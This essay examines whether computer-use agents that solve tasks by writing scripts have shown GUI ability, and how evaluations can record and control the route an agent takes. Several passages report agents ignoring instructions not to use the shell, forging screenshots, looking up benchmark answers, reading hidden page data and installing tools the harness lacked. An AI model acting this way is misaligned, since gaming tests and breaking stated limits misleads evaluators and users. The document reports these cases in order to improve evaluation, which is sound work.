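When an agent completes a puzzle by writing a search program, two observers may agree about everything that happened but disagree about whether the agent can solve the puzzle. "The agent can do X" can mean several things, and a working script is good evidence for only some of them.

### Four claims in one sentence

Take X to be filling the blank cells in a spreadsheet. Someone who says that an agent can do this might mean any of these:

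- Result: it can produce a sheet with the right values in the right cells.
- Usual procedure: it can do the job as people normally do, by selecting, typing and pasting in the spreadsheet program.
- Own method: it can work out a procedure that does the job.
- Restricted tools: it can do the job without certain tools, such as the terminal or the screen.

A successful openpyxl script is direct evidence that the agent can produce the required result, although one success on one file is weak evidence. It doesn't show whether the agent can do the task through the interface, because the agent never tried.

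How well a working script supports the own-method claim depends on where the script came from. An agent that inspects the file and writes a loop to suit it has devised a procedure. An agent that reproduces a textbook function from its training data, as models may do for the Tower of Hanoi, has shown only that it can recognise which known method fits. An agent that calls the ready-made `fill_blank_down` tool has shown even less, since someone else wrote the method.

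A working script also supports the restricted-tools claim for whatever tools the agent did without. The GPT-5.5 agent passed 79.1% of OSWorld tasks without seeing the screen. This is strong evidence that the model can do those tasks without the screen, but it doesn't show what the model could do without the shell.

### The argument that the procedure doesn't matter

People who accept a script as proof of ability are relying on an argument like this:

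1. An agent has an ability if it succeeds reliably across the relevant variations of a task.
2. With its scripts, the agent succeeds reliably across those variations.
3. So the agent has the ability.

Many evaluators assume something close to premise 1. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), for example, defines a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, without mentioning how the model gets its answers. It warns against reading much into a single failure, because the failure might come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

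The best-known objection to premise 1 comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It chooses each later reply the same way, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view called psychologism.

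Nobody could build this machine. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what "intelligence" means. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, premise 1 could still be true, provided the variations are wide enough to expose that behaviour.

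Even if Block is right, the objection counts against premise 1 only for abilities that are partly defined by how someone exercises them, such as reasoning or planning. Block accepts that the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, and denies only that it has intelligence, meaning something like thought or reason. Similarly, a program that reliably fills blank cells has the ability to fill them, whatever goes on inside it.

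Block also writes of the machine that "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." When a model writes a script during a task, the model is the programmer, so by Block's reasoning it deserves credit for the script. It deserves less credit if it copied the method. Block describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones's games look brilliant but are no evidence of intelligence, because Jones only copies the grandmasters' moves. A model that recites a memorised solver is more like Jones than a model that works out a solver for an unfamiliar game.

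Memorisation is a more practical problem for premise 1 than Block's machine. A model that has seen all the answers to a test will reliably succeed on it without having the ability. One remedy starts from an old idea in philosophy, that anyone who would do X if they tried can do X. Philosophers who apply this idea to language models need an undemanding notion of trying. They can say that a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at X. The model then has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some suitable set of conditions.

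A behavioural test for trying is to edit the input and check that the output changes when the edit matters to X and stays the same when it doesn't. In the blank-cells example, changing B2 from "North" to "West" should also change B3 and B4, while a new font or a reworded request should make no difference. The openpyxl loop passes this test, but a program that simply writes "North" into B3 and B4 fails it, even though both give the right output on the original file. Adding this test as a condition strengthens the argument because it excludes lucky and memorised successes without requiring any particular procedure.

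Premise 2 is harder to defend. Most benchmarks contain one version of each task, so a pass doesn't show that the agent can succeed across variations. The argument also doesn't establish which variations are relevant, because that depends on what someone wants to use the agent for. If a computer without a terminal is a relevant variation, an agent that can only write scripts will fail there and premise 2 is false. If every computer that matters has a terminal, premise 2 may well be true.

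### The argument that the procedure does matter

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of the test:

1. The evaluator set the task as a sign of some wider ability, such as visual planning.
2. A success is a sign of that ability only if the agent used it to succeed.
3. The script succeeded without using it.
4. So the success is no evidence that the agent has the wider ability.

A working script leaves open whether the agent has the ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or is capable of internally, from performance, which is what it does when tested. A system can perform well without the competence people assume it has, and it can have competence that its performance doesn't reveal. Babies, for example, are too clumsy to show that they know things fall. They drop their toys as if they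 had no idea, but when researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

An agent that always writes scripts could similarly have GUI skills that it never displays. Firestone gives another, closer example, in which many image-recognition networks labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant" because they relied on texture. Researchers then trained networks on images whose texture didn't help identify the object, and those networks classified by shape. Firestone interprets this to mean that the networks could always have used shape but had no need to. The comparison with agents is imperfect because those networks learned from new training, whereas an evaluator who blocks the shell tests what the existing model can already do.

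A failure is more informative once the obvious obstacles are gone. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would have been. Similarly, an agent's failure to use the interface is stronger evidence of a limit when the agent has a working mouse tool, enough time and a clear instruction to click.

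Each premise of the argument is open to an objection. One objection to premise 1 is that the person who set the task may have wanted only the result. Even when a task is a proxy for a wider ability, the link usually comes from experience with people, and people don't always use that ability. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) discusses players of Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate the shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. A test that required an agent to do all of this "in its head" would therefore require something that human players often don't do.

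In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks that only an unaided solution counts. But it doesn't justify inferring visual planning from scripted maze solutions, because an evaluator may want to test visual planning even if people often avoid using it.

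Premise 2 is too strict, because success on a task can be evidence of an ability the agent didn't use. If models that write good solvers also tended to be good at visual planning, a scripted solution would be some evidence of that ability. But evaluators would have to show this correlation, and LongPuzzleBench gives little reason to assume it, since access to code helped some models a great deal and made others perform worse.

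The most interesting objection is to premise 3. A model that writes a maze solver still has to read the maze and get the rules right, so it may use much of the ability that the script seems to bypass. Block insists that inner processes matter but does not require them to be human. He imagines Martians who behave like people but whose minds work very differently, and says that calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. Writing a search program might likewise be an unfamiliar way of planning.

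This objection is strong if the evaluator wants to measure planning in a broad sense, since choosing how to represent a problem and search for a solution is a large part of planning. But if the evaluator wants to measure the narrower ability to look at a maze and see several moves ahead, the objection is weak, because the program looks ahead, not the agent.

An agent can therefore have the ability to solve mazes even though its solutions aren't evidence that it can plan visually. The two arguments conflict only when people use one name for both abilities. For example, people use "computer use" to mean getting office work done, but sometimes also to mean operating a GUI.

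### Whether a tool can be part of the agent

Both arguments are about "the agent", but a scripted run involves a model, a harness and a program. Someone who credits the model alone treats the rest as equipment. Clark and Chalmers offer a reason to include more than the model. They argue that when a process outside the head does something we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, we should count that process as part of the thinking.

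Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Inga wants to go too, and remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They list four features that make the notebook count:

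- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what it says.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

If a shell is present in every run and the model routinely relies on its output, the shell has something like the first three features. A script that the model wrote earlier in the same run may come close to having the fourth, in whatever sense a model can accept anything. A terminal that is available in one deployment but missing from the next lacks the first feature.

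Critics have replied that one could equally adopt a rival principle, that thinking happens only inside the head, and that choosing between the two assumes an answer to the question. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by naming the system that earned the score, as in "GPT-5.5 with a shell passed 79.1%", which is true whether or not the shell is part of a mind.

Clark and Chalmers also consider an objection that is more useful for evaluation: real thinking uses only the resources a thinker can take anywhere, which they call the "Naked Mind". They think this has some merit, but reply that what matters is whether the tool is reliably available when needed. By that standard, whether a terminal is part of an agent's basic equipment depends on where the agent will work.

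### Four cases

If a clerk writes a macro to fill the blank cells in a sheet every month, few employers would say that the clerk can't do the job. The clerk has produced the result and devised the method, though the clerk gets less credit for the method if the macro came from Microsoft's sample page. The employer would probably also assume that the clerk could fill the cells by hand, because people who write macros usually can. That assumption isn't safe for a model, which may write perfect macros and still miss a small button. When an agent does the job, devising the macro is the model's ability, but producing the finished sheet is an ability of the model and harness together, since a model can't run anything by itself.

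Suppose an agent in an office books train tickets by sending requests to the railway's programming interface, and is then moved to a ticket kiosk that has a touchscreen and no terminal. The agent keeps the general ability to book tickets, because the model hasn't changed and would still succeed in other conditions, much as a pianist can still play the piano in a room without one. But it can't book tickets by script at the kiosk. That ability belonged to the model combined with a harness that had network access, and the kiosk doesn't provide that access. Using the touchscreen would be a further ability, and the agent's record in the office is no evidence that it has it.

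A third agent has saved its openpyxl script for the blank-cells task, a script that fills gaps in columns B to E. Someone then inserts a notes column to the left of the table, which moves the table to columns C to F. The saved script runs without an error, but it wrongly copies notes into the gaps in the notes column, fills columns C to E correctly, and leaves the gaps in F. The script can fill only one layout of one table. The model shows a more general ability than the script's if it looks at the new sheet and changes the column numbers, but rerunning the old script without looking doesn't show whether the model has that ability.

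A failure like this doesn't always matter. A user whose table never moves may need only the narrow ability, and a fixed program could be the safest way to provide it.

The last case is a script that keeps working after the model has been switched off. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, come close to it in an experiment. They took three completed runs of a task by an agent and had a model turn them into a program that accepts new inputs, such as the title and date of a calendar event. They tried this with three models on four Android tasks, and kept a program only if it could repeat the three original runs. Half of the 12 first attempts produced such a program. The researchers then gave each of the six programs 30 new inputs, and had the agent do the same tasks step by step:

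| What was tested | Successes | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program that repeats the original runs | 6 of 12 | 50.0 |
| Running the six programs on new inputs | 178 of 180 | 98.9 |
| Doing the same tasks step by step | 157 of 180 | 87.2 |

The three rates measure different abilities. The 98.9% rate covers only programs that had already passed a check, so it overstates how well the models write programs, while the 50% rate doesn't show how reliable a finished program is. Most of the gap between the programs and the agent comes from a single calendar program, which succeeded on all 30 inputs while the agent succeeded on 14. The other five programs together succeeded on 148 of 150 inputs, compared with 143 for the agent. The programs and the agent also ran on differently configured emulators, so the comparison isn't exact.

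In this experiment a model still read the title and date from each request, but if a person typed them into a form instead, the program could add calendar events without a model. The ability to add events would then belong to the program. Its successes would still be evidence that the model had once been able to write it, but not that anything could repair it.

Some systems use the model only when a script fails. *PreAct* (Bojie Li, 2026) describes a system that turns a successful run into a program and replays it 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent could repeat the task. A program for adding a phone contact checks for a field marked "First name" before it types and a button labelled "Save" before it finishes. If something is missing, the program stops and the agent takes over. Without the model, the program would still add contacts on an unchanged phone, but the system would lose its ability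 to recover. That ability depends on both the harness, which detects the problem, and the model, which deals with it.

*FlashScript* (2026) describes another mixture, in which fixed code calls a model only at set points that need judgement. If the model were switched off, a program that sorts complaints this way could still open the file and save the results, but it couldn't identify which complaints were urgent.

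### Changing what each route depends on

The kiosk and the moved column suggest a practical test. Every route depends on certain conditions, so an evaluator can change one and see whether the agent still succeeds. Clicking depends on the screen's layout and on the agent being able to see the screen. A script that edits a file depends on the file's format, the position of the data and permission to run code.

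Let s₀ be an agent's success rate on the original tasks, s_L its rate when the layout has changed, and s_F its rate when the file format has changed or the programming interface is blocked. The losses are

loss from layout = s₀ − s_L

loss from format or access = s₀ − s_F.

An agent that depends on clicking should show a loss mainly from the layout change, and one that depends on scripts should show a loss mainly from the other. For the blank-cells task, the expected results look like this:

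| Change | Agent that only clicks | Agent that writes a new script each time | Saved script without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values in the cells | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Menus and buttons moved | May fail | Passes | Passes |
| Table moved one column to the right | Passes | Passes if it inspects the file first | Fails, perhaps without an error |
| File saved as .ods, which openpyxl can't read | Passes | Passes if it finds another way to read the file | Fails |
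| Code blocked | Passes | Fails | Fails |

If an agent is really doing the task, its result should depend on the values in the cells, so changing them checks for memorised or hard-coded answers. The other changes affect only how the agent can do the task.

An agent that can both click and write scripts may show almost no loss from either change, because it can switch to the other method. This is strong evidence that the agent can produce the result, but it doesn't show how well the agent clicks, since it might have responded to a moved menu by writing a script. To measure clicking, the evaluator has to block scripts and then compare the original layout with the changed one. Blocking scripts also tests the restricted-tools claim directly.

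There is some evidence that changes to the screen hurt agents that click. *AgentHijack* (2026) shows a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, clicking in the wrong places after the screen resolution changed. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares interfaces with and without a stable layout and consistent controls. Success was higher on the interfaces that had them, rising from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-VL, from 13% to 23% for OpenCUA and from 18% to 45% for Agent-S3, though the Agent-S3 figures varied widely. This is indirect evidence for the test, because the study compared better and worse interfaces and did not move the controls of a familiar one.

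A script is safe from layout changes only if it bypasses the layout. The *PreAct* program for adding contacts taps the same buttons as a person instead of opening the phone's database, so renaming "Save" would stop it, though moving the button might not. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) argues that web scripts can survive cosmetic updates if they find elements by stable labels in the page's code, but that they fail when a site changes its structure. An agent that keeps looking at the page could in theory recover, but it might also continue with less confidence and do something destructive.

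Scripts that use a programming interface have a similar weakness. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a system that writes a program for each task using interfaces prepared in advance for each website. Someone has to update those interfaces when the site changes. For sites that change often, the paper recommends agents that work step by step.

Agents that read a page's structure also complicate the prediction. *RealGUINoise* (2026) reports that disturbances in the interface lowered task completion for every agent tested. Completion fell more for several agents that pick out elements of the page, including Browser-Use Agent, than for agents that work from screenshots, such as Claude Computer Use. So a large drop after a layout change doesn't prove that an agent was working from screenshots. The evaluator has to know what the agent reads as well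 as whether it clicks or writes code.

The sizes of the losses also need care, because blocking code removes a route completely, while moving a button only makes clicking harder. An agent could lose 60 points from the block and 10 from the moved button without being any better at clicking than at scripting. It is safer to compare several agents under the same change, including some whose route is already known. If an agent that can only click also fails when the file format changes, the new format has probably made the task harder.

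On a puzzle, the usual changes to layout and files may not reveal a solver script, because the script can still enter its moves by clicking. The evaluator can vary how far ahead the player has to look while keeping the board equally easy to read. An agent that plans each move itself should slow down or make more mistakes as the solutions get longer, but one that wrote a correct search program should hardly be affected until the search becomes too large for the computer. The evaluator can then change the rules to test where the program came from. If the ball in a maze now stops after three squares, a model that understands its solver can change a line or two, while one that only recalled a standard solver may go on sending moves for the old game.

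## How evaluations can take scripts into account

Evaluators can move a button or block a file format to see what an agent's method depends on, but they first have to decide whether to allow scripts. The choice depends on what they want to know. If a company plans to give an agent a terminal, a browser and its files, the test should allow the agent to use all of them, because the company wants to know how much work it can finish that way. But a company whose staff reach an old booking system through a remote desktop needs an agent that can click, so its test should allow only the graphical interface.

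Each test suits its own purpose. People go wrong when they run one and quote the score as an answer to the other question.

### Whether banning scripts is unfair to agents

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code come with a shell. A test that removes it measures a setup few of their customers will use, and will often make the agent look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues, who restricted each agent to one route, largely accept this. They write that deployed systems may freely mix screenshots, scripts, file edits and database access, and they do not claim that their results show the best such a system could do.

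An agent restricted to the interface may also do badly because the setup is unfamiliar. Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse on WeaveBench in OpenAI's harness than in Anthropic's, although the mouse and keyboard tools were the same. A model that normally has a shell could lose points for similar reasons when the shell is missing, and that loss would be poor evidence of how well it uses the interface.

These are good reasons not to present a GUI-only score as an agent's overall ability, but the score is still worth measuring because some software can only be used through its GUI. For the company with the booking system, the unrestricted score is the misleading one, since it includes tasks the agent solved with scripts, which it can't use on that system.

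In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change of harness or environment. They are answering a related objection, which they call "a win is a win", that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has shown capability too, and that evaluators shouldn't dictate the method. Their argument is right, but it doesn't count against every script. If the agent will have the same shell and the same kinds of files when it is deployed, its scripts should still work there, and the unrestricted score predicts its performance better.

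### Instructions and missing tools

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues enforced both of their conditions this way, and the method works in any harness as long as the model follows the instruction, which models don't always do. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 wrote that it wasn't allowed direct command-line access, then rearranged a document from the shell anyway. Li and colleagues also prohibited forged screenshots, but agents still forged them.

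An evaluator who relies on telling agents not to use scripts has to read the trajectories to check whether they complied, and should publish the number of runs that didn't. Scoring those runs zero penalises disobedience, but an agent that disobeyed may still be able to use the interface. Repeating the task on a machine where scripts don't work would show whether it can.

Removing tools restricts an agent more than instructing it not to write scripts, but the tools have to be missing from the computer as well as from the harness. In one OSWorld run, Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl and pandas even though the harness had no tool for executing code. An evaluator who checked only the harness's list of tools would have counted this run as one done by clicking.

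To fully prevent agents from scripting, the evaluator has to remove the terminal, any editor that contains one (as VS Code does), the office suite's macro editor and the browser's developer tools from the virtual machine. Removing any of these might break something that a person would need, so someone should complete every task by hand on the modified machine before an agent tries it. The evaluator also has to drop tasks that explicitly ask for the command line, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor.

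A "GUI only" test needs to define what counts as using the GUI. A formula filled down a column is in a sense a small program, but it's also ordinary spreadsheet use, and a test that banned it would measure a kind of clicking that no skilled user does. An evaluator could reasonably allow formulas and ban macros, as long as they state this in the published rules.

### Tasks that need both routes

WeaveBench instead aims for tasks that an agent can't finish by a single route. Each task had to require both seeing or doing something in the GUI and changing something through commands or code, within the same run. An expert's solution also had to alternate between the two, and the work had to carry information across several applications. An independent reviewer checked each task against these rules, and three pilot agents tried it.

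Li and colleagues labelled each task with the operations it requires, so that others could audit the rule. The labels come from their list of 19 operations that they consider tied to one channel. In one task, the agent has to find out why a small web server crashes. The operating system's record of the crash is available only from the command line. Li and colleagues also count the debugger's window as necessary, because it displays the source code, the call stack and the memory together. The labels are expert judgements, and some are more secure than others. A programmer might dispute the one for the debugger's window, since command-line debuggers print the same information piece by piece.

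All 114 tasks have at least one operation on each side. But two of the 19 operations, producing a structured data file and observing an application on the screen, follow from the benchmark's required deliverables. Eleven tasks have no other operations, so they need the GUI only because the agent has to supply screenshots. Only 50 tasks have at least two operations on each side.

Li and colleagues tested the rule by rerunning four models in the same harness, OpenClaw, with one set of tools missing:

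| Model | Both: passed (%) | Command line only: passed (%) | GUI only: passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 18.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

For Opus 4.7, that is 40, 4 and 2 tasks out of 114. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it supports the claim that these agents can't do the tasks by one route.

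The GUI-only result is weaker evidence that the tasks can't be done through the GUI alone. Li and colleagues attribute the result to screenshots filling the model's context window before the task ended. The model might have done better with the same GUI tools if the harness had discarded old screenshots. Removing the GUI tools also doesn't necessarily stop a model from using the GUI, because GPT-5.5 often controlled the mouse from the shell when it had both the shell and the GUI tools.

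A WeaveBench score is best read as a measure of how well an agent coordinates GUI and code work. An agent that clicks well but can't patch a configuration file will fail, and so will one that can patch the file but clicks badly. The breakdown by type of work doesn't isolate GUI skill either. Li and colleagues report that the two most GUI-heavy categories, 3D work and design, were the worst for every model that passed more than a few tasks, but in their own figures GPT-5.5 did best on design, passing 40% of the tasks.

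### Running each task both ways

An evaluator can measure how much an agent's score depends on scripts by running the same tasks twice, once with any method allowed and once with only the GUI, and reporting both scores. Zhou and colleagues came close to this with their 440 matched tasks, but they compared two restricted conditions. They suggest evaluating unrestricted agents next.

Pairing the runs makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. Let n be the number of tasks, b the number that the agent passes only when every route is open, and c the number that it passes only when restricted to the GUI. The difference between the two scores is

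(b − c) / n,

and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Agent B, the invented agent that scripted 45% of 361 tasks and clicked through the rest, passed 288 tasks (79.8%) when it could use any method. Suppose it passes 257 (71.2%) when it can only click, with 40 tasks passed only in the first condition (b) and 9 only in the second (c). The difference is 31 tasks, or 8.6 percentage points. With the same tasks in both conditions, the standard error is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.9 to 12.3 points. With a separate set of 361 tasks for each condition, the standard error would be about 3.2 points.

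The second run also shows how B does by clicking on the 162 tasks it chose to script, which a breakdown by route couldn't show. Without that result, B's overall success rate by clicking could have been anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If B passes 128 of those 162 tasks by clicking, it can use the interface competently but is more reliable with scripts, whereas passing only 20 would mean it depends on scripts.

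The main drawback is cost. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting cost about $72 per task in the cheaper of its two configurations, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the 108 tasks. A GUI-only pass could cost more if it took more steps. Rerunning only the tasks that the agent scripted would be cheaper. For B, that would mean 162 extra runs instead of 361, assuming its results on the other tasks would stay about the same.

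Paired tasks also have to be possible both with a script and through the interface. Zhou and colleagues removed tasks whose outcome depended on one method or that had no meaningful counterpart in the other. This makes their comparison fairer, but it leaves out the tasks where the choice of method matters most.

The two conditions can easily differ in more than whether the agent uses the interface or writes scripts. On LongPuzzleBench, for example, the code setting also changed when agents received screenshots. The model, prompt, time limit and screenshot tool should stay the same as far as possible. Even the same time limit may constrain GUI agents more, since Zhou and colleagues report average times of 456 seconds for their best GUI agent and 188 seconds for their best command-line agent.

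### Recording the route

Evaluators can let an agent use any method in a single run and still record how it worked. *OSWORLD 2.0*, by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, classifies how four models spent their effort. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 put about 37% into these and 37% into the GUI. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, but each completed around 13 to 14%. These results don't show which style is better, because each model was run only once and the models differ in many other ways.

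The records help explain the failures. In a purchasing task, agents had to add approved orders to a workbook while new messages kept changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one person's approval. Failing scores alone would not have shown that the two agents needed different fixes.

The share of steps that use the interface or a script is a poor guide to how much of the work each did, though. WeaveBench's count of GUI calls nearly doubled when Li and colleagues classified shell commands by what they did, and the native GUI action ratio on LongPuzzleBench counts a whole solution sent in one call as one step. Across the models in *OSWORLD 2.0*, 27.4% of actions were clicks, 24.7% were terminal commands and 13.9% were waiting, but a single terminal command might list a folder or rewrite a spreadsheet.

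Evaluators learn more by classifying each task by what made the change that the checker tests. For tasks that end in a saved file, the operating system can log which program wrote to it. If Python wrote the workbook, the agent scripted the edit, even if it took many screenshots first. If Calc wrote it, the agent probably worked through the interface, although a person or model should check for a script that sent the clicks. This method fails when the agent writes a program to solve a puzzle and then enters the moves with the mouse. Evaluators therefore need to report mixed runs as a separate category and explain how they assigned runs to it.

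*OSWORLD 2.0* also labels whether a run tested the intended ability. The researchers tagged each task with the difficulties it contains, such as a screen that keeps changing, and then labelled runs by three models. "Handled" means that the agent met the difficulty and dealt with it, and "blocked" means that the difficulty made it fail. "Untested" means that the agent either failed earlier for some other reason or took a shortcut past the difficulty.

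In one task, a pop-up moves around a booking site, and agents click where its close button used to be. An agent that made the booking by sending a request straight to the site's server would never have to click the moving button. That run should count as untested for timing, even if the booking is correct. An evaluator could report handled / (handled + blocked) as the success rate on that difficulty, along with the number of untested runs. Because "handled" includes workarounds that are consistent with the task, someone still has to decide which workarounds qualify.

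### Reading the trajectories

Most of these records require someone to read what the agent did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), shows what such reading can find. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web use and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs totaling 2.5 billion tokens, or around 115,000 per run. The researchers used language models to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks.

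Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and looked up the answer. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also found from the logs that one of the agent harnesses they had taken from earlier work leaked benchmark data to the model. They had already paid for those runs and had to throw them out. On another benchmark, the prompt told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 withheld answers even after finding the information it needed. Judged by pass rates alone, the agents that looked up answers would have seemed more capable than they were, and Claude Opus 4.1 less capable.

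The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar distortions in 6,390 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests, in which nine models attempted 71 tasks ten times each. Staff read a sample of failures, then counted messages and tool calls, and finally searched for phrases and had another model label individual messages. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, nearly every message was a refusal. The model usually typed its apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These runs had counted as failures in the pass rate, so AISI could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks.

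The same thing could happen in a GUI-only test, where an agent that spent its whole budget trying to open a missing terminal would get the same score of zero as one that kept clicking the wrong button. Counting commands or searching for a phrase is an easy way to find such runs. Searching for "openpyxl" would also find many scripted spreadsheet tasks, but searching for "python" would not work in a harness where agents write Python for every click.

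Kirgis and colleagues propose some rules for log analysis. The evaluator should decide beforehand what the analysis is for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts from the purpose, which may be as simple as checking that the evaluation worked. The log has to include the instructions, since nobody can tell whether a script broke a rule without seeing the rule. People should check the labels on runs that weren't used to write the criteria. The evaluator should also count a behaviour separately in runs that passed and runs that failed. If nearly all of an agent's scripts occur in failed runs, scripts can't have inflated its score by much.

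Their own example is the airline part of τ-bench, the benchmark with simulated customers. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including database errors and reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the share of tasks passed in all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. By these figures, the models consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the score. The researchers had begun by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, a method that finds unfair failures more easily than unfair passes. The benchmark has unfair passes too, since an agent that does nothing can pass some of its tasks.

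Reading so many logs by hand is impractical, so evaluators use language models as judges. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is affordable. In a simple harness, an agent rereads its whole history before each step. If each step adds one unit of text, the agent reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units over 100 steps, while a judge reads the finished 100-unit log once. The saving in money is smaller because providers charge less for text that a model has just read, and because refining the judging criteria takes several passes. But judging should still cost much less than running the agent again.

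Errors are the more serious problem. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of scripted runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10% of the runs really are scripted, the judge flags 9% correctly and 4.5% wrongly, so a third of its flags are mistakes. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the total. With h as the share of scripted runs that the judge catches and f as the share of other runs that it wrongly flags,

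true share = (flagged share − f) / (h − f).

In this example, the correction gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. Estimating h and f requires comparing the model's labels with human labels. AISI did not validate its model's labels this way, but it lists doing so among the improvements it would like to make. The correction also adjusts only the total and can't identify which flagged runs are mistakes.

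The trajectories should be public where possible so that others can check the labels. Those from the verified OSWorld runs of Xie and colleagues are public. Kirgis and colleagues expect some developers to resist publication because of privacy, trade secrets or the risk that answers leak into training data. They suggest removing sensitive details or giving access only to independent evaluators.

### OSWorld 2.0 and WindowsWorld

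Two benchmarks from 2026 show the current state of practice. One is *OSWORLD 2.0*, which OpenAI and Meta have already used to evaluate GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1, according to XLANG Lab. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, a set of Windows tasks for 16 professional roles.

| | *OSWORLD 2.0* | *WindowsWorld* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 181, of which 78% involve several applications |
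| Actions | Anthropic's computer-use tool or pyautogui code | Mostly pyautogui code |
| Step limit | 500 | 15 to 40, depending on difficulty |
| Scripts | Possible and common | Outside the stated rules, but PowerShell and Windows Terminal are among the applications |
| Checks | Final state, about 27 checkpoints per task | Final state and about 5 intermediate states per task |
| Main grader | Programs, with models deciding 11.5% of the score | A model that reads the trajectory |

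*OSWORLD 2.0* describes GUI operation as the main thing it evaluates, but it scores the final state and lets agents reach it in other ways. Audits before release looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user wanted, for example through files, programming interfaces or browser storage. They also looked for correct solutions that the checkers undervalued. These audits make it less likely that a script earns undeserved credit, but the score still doesn't measure GUI operation.

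The researchers later examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. In about 14%, they extracted hidden information from an application, for instance by using the browser's programming interface to read data that the page didn't display. The researchers treat this as a safety concern and report it separately from the score. An agent can therefore earn full marks for a run that the researchers would consider risky, so readers have to look at both results.

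Epoch AI's copy of the results lists each run's reasoning setting, tool setting, step limit and estimated cost. With the tool setting that let it send several actions at once, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 18.5% when it had to send them one at a time. None of these four fields records how much of the work the agent did with scripts.

*WindowsWorld* limits agents to ordinary GUI operations, without internal programming interfaces or privileged system calls, but they may still be able to write scripts. 18 of its tasks involve PowerShell and 9 involve Windows Terminal, and an agent that can open either one with the mouse can write a script there. Agents also have a reason to do so, because the step limits are tight. The hardest feasible tasks take an expert at least 28 actions on average, and agents get 40 steps.

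The intermediate checks don't show which route an agent took. The designers removed conditions such as clicking a particular button and kept states such as "the target file is open", so that agents could use menus or keyboard shortcuts. But an agent that edits the file with a script may never open it in a window, and could fail that checkpoint despite producing the right result. The judge seems fairly reliable. Its agreement with two human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.87 on 518 checkpoints and 0.83 on final results, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

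### A worked score report

The invented results for Agent B are enough to illustrate a full report. For simplicity, in every run here the agent made the decisive change either with a script or by clicking, never both.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
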